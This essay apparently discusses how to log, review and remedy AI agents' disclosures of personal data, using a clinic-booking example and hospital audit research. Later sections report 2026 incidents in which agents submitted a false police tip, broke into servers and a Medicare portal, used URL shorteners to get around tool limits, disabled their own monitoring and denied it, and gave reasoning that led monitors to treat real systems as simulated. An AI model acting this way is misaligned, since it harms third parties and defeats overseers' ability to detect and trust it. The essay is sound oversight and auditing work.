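A searchable history helps the user answer questions that come up later, such as what to tell the insurer when the referral letter turns out to be wrong. For this, the user needs to group entries by recipient. The clinic may have received a birth date in March and an insurance number in December, and only a view by recipient would show the two together. Grouping by task works better for the summary, since the reader wants to know what the errand involved.

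The most useful combination is probably an alert for the rare disclosure that is sensitive and unnecessary, a short summary after each errand, and a full history behind it. For the booking, the summary could look like this:

> **Appointment booked: Tuesday 8 December, 10:40, Elm Road Clinic**
>
> **Please check this.** The clinic has your partner's phone number, which its form didn't require.
> [Ask the clinic to delete it] [Stop sharing this number]
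>
> | Who received data | What they received | Why |
> |---|---|---|
> | Elm Road Clinic and Elm Road Systems | Your name, birth date and insurance number; your partner's phone number | To book the appointment |
> | Your insurer | A summary of your referral letter, with your diagnosis | To check that your policy covers the visit |
> | The search company | The name of your condition | To look up the condition |
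> | The company that runs the AI model | All of the above, your full referral letter and your calendar | To run the agent |
>
> [Show exactly what was sent]
> This list doesn't cover what these companies did with your data afterwards.

The table lists only categories, and the user can tap once to see the exact text. This keeps the insurance number off a screen that a colleague might glance at, and lets a user who doubts the label "summary" read what the insurer received. Even the word "diagnosis" is revealing, so none of this should appear on a locked phone.

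The screen lists the phone number first because the agent could have done the job without it and because it identifies someone who had no say, though some users will think the insurer belongs at the top. A developer could test the screen by asking people to read it for a minute and then name the companies that now have the diagnosis. Anyone who names only the insurer has missed the model provider, and perhaps the search company, which can guess the diagnosis.

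### Telling the partner

The partner wouldn't be told anything by default, and might find out only when the clinic rings. The GDPR doesn't require a private user to answer the partner's questions, and people can't ask about an agent they have never heard of, as the Irish regulator's statement implies.

The harness could automatically notify other people when the agent shares their data. Guo and colleagues argue that people affected by an agent's messages should be able to tell that an agent was involved, and that its user shouldn't be the only one who decides what it shares about others. But a notice would also disclose information about the user. For example, "Elm Road Clinic has your number as an emergency contact" reveals that the user is seeing a doctor there, which the user may not have told anyone. People would also get so many notices that most would soon ignore them. An agent arranging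 a dinner for eight would send seven messages about who now has whose address.

Answering on request produces far fewer messages, but the request could come from someone dangerous. Suppose the user is planning to leave an abusive partner and the agent has given the partner's name to a lawyer. If the partner asks what the agent has shared about them, a truthful answer exposes the plan. A refusal can expose it too, if the agent normally answers. The harness could send a code to the partner's phone to verify who is asking, but the partner would pass that check.

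The record can still help the partner even if they have no access to it. On the user's instruction, the harness could ask the clinic to delete the partner's number, and the partner wouldn't need to know which clinic it was. In ordinary cases, the user could approve a short reply, such as "a health care provider had your number as an emergency contact and I've asked them to delete it". This leaves the decision with the user, which is unsatisfactory for a partner who has good reason to distrust them.

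It would be better for an agent to ask before it enters another person's details in an optional field, because then no notice or answer is needed afterwards. The case for answering requests is much stronger when an organisation runs the agent, because the GDPR generally requires an answer and a company has staff who can check a request for risks to others. I would not make notification automatic when a private user runs the agent.

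### Who does the checking

Maarja Kirss of Estonia's data protection authority argues that visible records prevent misuse. According to Plantera's account of an interview with Kirss, officials are less likely to search records out of curiosity when they know that citizens can see each look-up. Fines are typically no more than €100, so the deterrent is knowing that somebody may notice. This is plausible, but Kirss gives no figures for snooping before and after the tracker was introduced, and the yearly complaints show that some snooping continues.

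But a log could turn oversight into unpaid work for users. In a round table printed in Riigikogu Toimetised (2026), the Estonian parliament's journal, a participant reported finding about five suspicious look-ups in their own records and planned to ask about each one. The participant concluded that people should have some duty to monitor how others use their data. Someone who cares for small children or reads the official language poorly may not have time to write to five institutions. A company could also point to the unread log and claim that the user had the chance to object.

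Supporters can reply that not everyone has to check their records. If a system makes excessive queries about 10,000 people and one in a hundred checks, a hundred people will see the problem, and fixing it will also protect the other 9,900. Something like this seems to have happened with Estonia's automatic queries. If an agent product sent emergency contacts to every clinic, the same disclosure would appear in thousands of users' records, and a few attentive users could expose the practice.

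That reply fails for one-off mistakes. If an agent misreads one letter and sends one diagnosis to the wrong company, the entry appears only in that user's record, so other users can't find it for them. Deterrence is also weaker here, because fear of being noticed can influence the company that sells the agent, but there is no curious clerk to deter. CORDE shares this weakness because it relies on users, or someone they trust, to read the log.

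Some patterns are also invisible to people who see only their own records. Andmekaitse Inspektsioon reprimanded a party for querying the electronic land register by people's personal identification codes about 189,000 times, mainly over six days in early 2024. Complaints prompted the investigation, according to its *Noomitus ja menetluse lõpetamise teade* (2024). An affected person might see a single look-up of their property and think it harmless, because the scale is visible only to someone with many people's entries.

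I think users should get the record, as supporters argue, because they know things an auditor doesn't, such as whether they ever agreed to involve the insurer. But I think the critics are right that the operator or vendor should still be responsible for routine checking, and a user's silence should never count as approval. Estonia's tracker offers a model for this division of work, since institutions that connect to it also get a tool for their internal auditors.

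### What to do about a bad entry

Revoking access is the quickest remedy and the most limited. Disconnecting the booking tool stops further disclosures through it, but the clinic still has the number. Revoking access may also leave the cause in place. In this errand, the number came from the agent's standing instructions. Unless the user deletes it from those instructions or restricts its use there, the agent may give it to the next clinic through a different tool.

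A user who wants the data removed has to ask the recipient to delete it. A good entry supplies nearly everything the request needs: the company's name, the date, the item and a reference the company can search for. The clinic has little reason to keep an unneeded phone number, though it will probably need the insurance number for billing. Deletion is less effective at a model provider because, as EFF notes, a company typically can't remove the influence of someone's data once it has trained a model on it. The user therefore has to opt out of training before the errand.

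A complaint to the regulator makes sense when the recipient refuses, doesn't reply or has done something serious. In Estonia, patients who distrust an entry in their health log first ask the clinic or hospital, which has a month to explain, and then turn to the regulator, Andmekaitse Inspektsioon, which is short of staff. Its head, Pille Lehis, writes in the *2025 Aastaraamat* that complaints reached a record in 2025 while the authority faced budget cuts. Many began as quarrels between neighbours or relatives, and Lehis asks people to try talking to the other person first, because each letter takes time from investigations that could matter more.

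A regulator would probably give low priority to a partner's complaint about one phone number. It would have more reason to investigate a complaint that an agent sends emergency contacts to clinics whose forms don't ask for them, especially if several users attached exported entries showing the same fault.

| Bad entry | First step | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic got a phone number it didn't need | Ask the clinic to delete it, and change the agent's instructions | Complain to the regulator, preferably with other users |
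| The insurer got a diagnosis the user never agreed to share | Revoke the agent's access to the insurer, and ask the insurer what it did with the summary | Complain to the regulator, with the entry as evidence |
| The agent sent data to a company the user doesn't recognise | Disconnect the tool, and ask its developer who the company is | Report it to the agent's vendor and the regulator |
| The model provider received a letter the agent didn't need to read | Delete the chat, and limit which files the agent can open | Ask the provider to confirm deletion |

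## Reviewing records to catch misbehaving agents

Operators and vendors can compare the disclosure records of thousands of agents, which no single user can do. They may want to stop a wrongful disclosure, find it afterwards, explain it or discourage the next one, and success at one of these aims is not evidence of success at the others.

| Use of the record | Example from the booking errand | What would show that it works |
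|---|---|---|
| Stopping a disclosure | The harness holds back the partner's phone number because the clinic's form doesn't require it | On the same tasks, fewer wrongful disclosures reach recipients with the check on than with it off |
| Finding it later | A reviewer notices that a diagnosis went to a company with no part in the task | Reviewers find a known share of planted cases within a known time |
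| Establishing cause and responsibility | An investigator works out whether the model, the harness or the user's instructions led to the disclosure | In cases with a known cause, investigators who have the record identify it more often than those who don't |
| Deterring the next one | A vendor stops collecting emergency contacts because someone may notice | People or agents who expect a review offend less than a comparable group who don't |

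Keeping the number from the clinic requires a check that stops the disclosure before the data leaves, as in CORDE. An entry written afterwards can still serve the other three purposes.

### From fixed rules to a human decision

A sensible first step is to run checks that need no judgement. Software can flag an entry with no recorded authority, an approval that an agent has used twice, or a disclosure made after the user withdrew permission. These checks work only if the records include the fields they rely on. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study that ran existing agent logs through a rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so for rules that depend on earlier events, the checker could only flag risky types of action.

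The next check compares each disclosure with a list of who may receive what for the task. For the booking, the clinic may receive the user's name, birth date and insurance number, the insurer may receive the summary, and the search company may receive the name of the condition. Any other disclosure needs a closer look. The operator can write a standard list for each type of errand and let the user add to it. If a model drafts the list, it should do so before it reads any web page or email, because text planted there could add a recipient.

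The list also has to be part of the software. According to the same paper, researchers who examined the instruction files that developers write for agents found that 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules had no matching control in the harness, so the model could ignore those rules.

Software must also check the final destination of each request. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A recorder that logged only the shortening service would miss the real recipient.

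A statistical or AI screen then scores the entries for problems that fixed rules miss, such as a summary with far more medical detail than the insurer needs. The screen can assess only what the recorder has recognised, and AudAgent's detector missed a quarter of personal items even on the easier of its two tests.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had used this kind of sequence to search about 481 million transcripts of agent runs, after its models broke into real systems during security tests. Simple software looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

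However, an agent's explanation can mislead an AI screen. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one Anthropic considers most worrying, which involved Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitors to treat the systems under attack as simulated. A screen for disclosures could reduce this risk by scoring each entry twice, first without the agent's stated purpose and then with it. A large drop in the score when the purpose is included would be a reason to send the entry to a person.

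That person needs the user's request, the source of the data, the approval and, if the case is still unclear, the encrypted content. They can also ask the user, who may know at once whether the insurer was supposed to be involved. A reviewer of disclosures may still dismiss a valid warning as a false positive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff sometimes did this with automated warnings about flawed training environments, which left those environments in use for longer. An operator can require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person recheck some of them.

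If the reviewer confirms a wrongful disclosure, the operator should suspend the agent or tool, save the evidence before it is routinely deleted, and tell the recipient and the people affected. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should be able to start this process. The GDPR normally gives a controller 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, but that period doesn't start while the entry recording the disclosure remains unread.

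### Eighteen real alerts among a thousand

Suppose that an operator's agents make 100,000 disclosures a day and that 20 of them are wrongful. A screen catches 90 per cent of the wrongful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

- real alerts: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- false alerts: 99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Reviewers get about 1,018 alerts, with more than 50 harmless entries on average for each real one. At five minutes each, the alerts take 85 hours to review, a full day's work for about eleven people. Reviewers who have to reject so many harmless entries could easily start rejecting everything.

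Catching more of the wrongful disclosures barely raises the share of alerts that are real. A screen that caught all 20 instead of 18 would still produce the same thousand false alerts. Reducing the false-flag rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent helps much more, because 18 of about 118 alerts would then be real.

Limiting the recipients in advance also helps. Suppose that 2,000 of the day's disclosures go to someone who isn't on the task's list, and that these include half of the wrongful ones. The same screen then gives:

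| Recipient | Disclosures | Wrongful | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | 2,000 | 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| On the list | 98,000 | 10 | 9 | 980 | 0.9% |
| All | 100,000 | 20 | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |

Reviewers who start with the unlisted recipients find half of the real cases after checking 29 alerts, which takes about two and a half hours. The harness could instead hold every disclosure to an unlisted recipient until the user approves it. This could stop all ten wrongful disclosures, including the one the screen misses, but it would also interrupt 1,990 harmless ones and depend on users refusing the right requests.

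The wrongful disclosures to listed recipients remain as hard to find as before. One example is the disclosure of the partner's phone number to the clinic, since any sensible list for a booking would include the clinic. A list that pairs each recipient with permitted categories of data would catch this, because it would allow the clinic to receive the user's insurance number but not another person's phone number. Such lists take longer to write and will sometimes block the disclosure of an emergency contact that a clinic needs.

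All these figures are invented, and an operator would struggle to measure its own. Each day, the screen in the example leaves nearly 99,000 entries unflagged, and two of them are wrongful disclosures. Someone who rereads 1,000 of those entries at random has about a 2 per cent chance of finding one. An operator can learn more by planting wrongful disclosures, addressed to stand-ins for real companies, and counting how many the screen flags.

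### How hospitals look for snooping

Hospitals have faced a similar problem for years. Their systems log which employees open which patients' files, and nearly all of that access is legitimate.

In *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access to electronic health records* (2011), Boxwala, Kim and colleagues asked privacy officers to label 1,291 look-ups as suspicious or appropriate. They trained two statistical models on these, using 26 features of each look-up. They then tested the models on 58 other look-ups that the hospital had separately investigated and found improper. One model flagged 79 per cent of them and the other 76 per cent, while a simpler baseline flagged none.

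That is a good detection rate, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the models would raise on an ordinary day. All 58 look-ups in the second test were improper, and the researchers had selected the 1,291 in the first set for labelling rather than taking them as they came.

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes software that searched a hospital's data for a reason why an employee might have opened a file, such as an appointment with the patient. It found one for more than 94 per cent of look-ups. This method resembles the list of permitted recipients and has the same two weaknesses. First, if software could explain 94 per cent of 100,000 disclosures, someone would still have to check the other 6,000. Second, the software may find a true explanation that isn't the reason the employee opened the file, as when a nurse who had an appointment with the patient on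 Tuesday opens the file again on Friday out of curiosity.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 that their agents had acted improperly on real websites and systems. Many of the cases happened in internal tests, sometimes with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are poor evidence of how often a personal assistant would misbehave. They give a better indication of how long misconduct can go unnoticed in a company's logs.

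On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information to the Philadelphia police. Claude filled in the site's form as though it might know something about an unsolved killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not learn of this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

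Anthropic could identify the date, the model and its task from its records. Fortune doesn't explain how or when the company found the entry. The website had a copy of the false tip all along, but only Anthropic's records showed that an AI model had sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident.

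The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified each US government agency involved. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement of the impact.

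OpenAI took about as long to report a breach in Australia. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

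The logs let OpenAI describe which kinds of file the agent had read and state that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or other personal information. That reassurance is valuable to the people in those records, but, as with Copilot's audit log, it is only as reliable as the log is complete.

Better detection could have shortened only part of the delay, because at least 29 of the 83 days between the breach and the email came after OpenAI had recorded the incident. An operator that wants to notify people quickly therefore needs a deadline and a current contact for each recipient, as well as good detection.

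In another case, the victim noticed the attack first. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), the main part of the attack began on 8 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

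A search can also miss relevant logs. Anthropic found three of its four security-test incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while collecting files for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. In them they found the fourth incident, which dated from January and had been in the logs for about seven months.

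The Next Web concluded in September that the two companies had discovered such breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, and "not once by automated detection". That last claim is too strong if automated detection includes searches of old logs, since Anthropic used an AI agent for its first scan. But the claim is right about real-time detection, because none of these searches stopped an agent while it was acting.

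Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now has a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an action, the system blocks it before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. This is encouraging, though it tested them on cases it already knew about.

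OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI could identify the denial as false only because it had other evidence. An agent that can change the settings of its own recorder can damage the evidence a reviewer would need. Agents should therefore not have permission to change those settings, and any change should alert a person immediately.

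### Finding the cause

Once a reviewer finds a wrongful disclosure, somebody has to work out why it happened, and existing logs are often little help. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark of failures in groups of cooperating agents, where the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2 per cent of cases.

A log of tool calls may miss the decisive event. Suppose the user begins a long errand with "don't tell my insurer about the diagnosis". Later the conversation grows too long and the harness condenses it. In one test that the paper cites, condensing preserved an average of only 17 per cent of the user's constraints. If the instruction is lost in this step and the agent then sends the insurer the referral summary, a log of tool calls makes it look as though the model disobeyed. A record of the condensing step would show that the model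 no longer had the instruction and that the fault lay in the harness.

The paper proposes making a record each time the harness moves information between the prompt, the session history, the agent's memory and the outside world. It tests this on 240 runs with deliberately introduced faults. The fuller records made it possible to locate causes and find violations that logs of tool calls alone had missed. This is direct evidence for better records, but only when researchers introduce the faults and software does the analysis. It doesn't show how well a human investigator would do with an unfamiliar case.

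Responsibility may also lie with people whose decisions never appear in the run. Ojewale and colleagues describe an invented bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was live, which prompt settings it used, who approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations, the researchers write, that information is scattered across configuration files, engineering logs and email threads. A disclosure record entry should therefore identify the version precisely enough for an investigator to find out who approved it.

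Reviewers sometimes need the full transcript to explain why an agent misbehaved. In July, Anthropic described its security-test incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed their targets were simulated. Anthropic later reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

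Nobody could repeat that experiment with a record that contains only labels and hashes. If an operator stores the content separately for a month to protect privacy, and reviewers take 81 days to notice a problem, the content will be gone by then. The operator can review records faster, keep the content longer, or accept that it won't be able to explain some incidents. For an agent that handles medical letters, faster review is the best option because it adds no further risk of a leak.

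Dai and colleagues came closest to testing whether a record improves oversight. They found that models diagnosed coding faults much better with a log of the run than with the final code alone. But finding a programming error differs from noticing that a clinic got a phone number it didn't need. Ojewale and colleagues support their case with invented scenarios and working software. None of this work compares reviewers with and without disclosure records on the same agents and the same misconduct, so there is no good estimate of how many more wrongful disclosures a record would help people catch.

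### Warnings that deter people

The best evidence for deterrence comes from a large academic medical centre. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (Culbertson, Jiang and Bai, 2022) followed 444 of its employees who had opened patients' records without authorisation. The centre emailed a warning to 219 of them and sent nothing to the other 225.

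| Group | Employees | Offended again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned by email | 219 | 4 | 2% |
| Not warned | 225 | 90 | 40% |

The difference is too large to be due to chance. But the trial covered only one hospital, the paper describes it as nonrandomised, and Culbertson headed a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals. The trial also measured repeat offences by people who had already been caught, so it didn't test whether monitoring discourages a first offence.

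The hospital also logged the unwarned group's access, yet two in five of them did it again. Behaviour changed when people received a message showing that somebody had read the log.

An AI agent may not respond to a warning email as an employee would, because it usually starts a new run without any memory of the last one and has no job, salary or reputation to lose. A warning can influence it only if the harness puts the warning in its prompt or memory, or if the developer uses the incident in training.

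If a developer trains an agent on the record by penalising it whenever the monitor flags it, the agent may learn to evade the monitor rather than stop misbehaving. Anthropic added a live classifier to its training environments and, to avoid this problem, modified the classifier so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

Anthropic found some evidence that expecting to be observed can make a model less candid. Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

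An operator can remove a tool or block a recipient for every copy of an agent at once, a remedy that a hospital lacks for curious nurses. Deterrence still matters for the people around the agent, such as an employee who prompts it to look up a neighbour.

### When agents report themselves

A reviewer's work would be much easier if agents admitted what they had done. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to do this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model answers, it writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The training rewards the report only for honesty, and an admission doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer, so hiding a violation doesn't protect the model's score.

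In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of runs. The share of violations it concealed depends on how often it misbehaved. It would be about one in eleven if the model misbehaved in half of all runs, but nearly half if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. An operator that wants to rely on confessions needs to know what share of violations the agent admits, as measured on tasks like the operator's own.

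A model also can't report a violation that it hasn't recognised. An agent that enters the partner's number in an optional field because it believes the clinic requires it may honestly report that it shared only what was necessary. Similarly, an agent that has lost the user's instruction about the insurer can't report that it broke that instruction.

Other reports are unreliable for less innocent reasons. The OpenAI agent's denial that it had weakened its monitoring was false, and the company could check it. Claude Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers to follow-up questions about its attack, and Anthropic found weak evidence that some of its statements didn't match its internal state. Anthropic now accepts that the model's statements were too weak a basis for the company's July account of the incidents. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming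 harder to monitor.

Self-reports are still worth collecting because they take little effort and can point to a disclosure that the screen scored as harmless. An operator could ask the agent for one after each errand and send any admission, with the matching entry, to a person. Errands without an admission should still go through the usual checks, since a clean self-report may only mean that the agent missed its own mistake.
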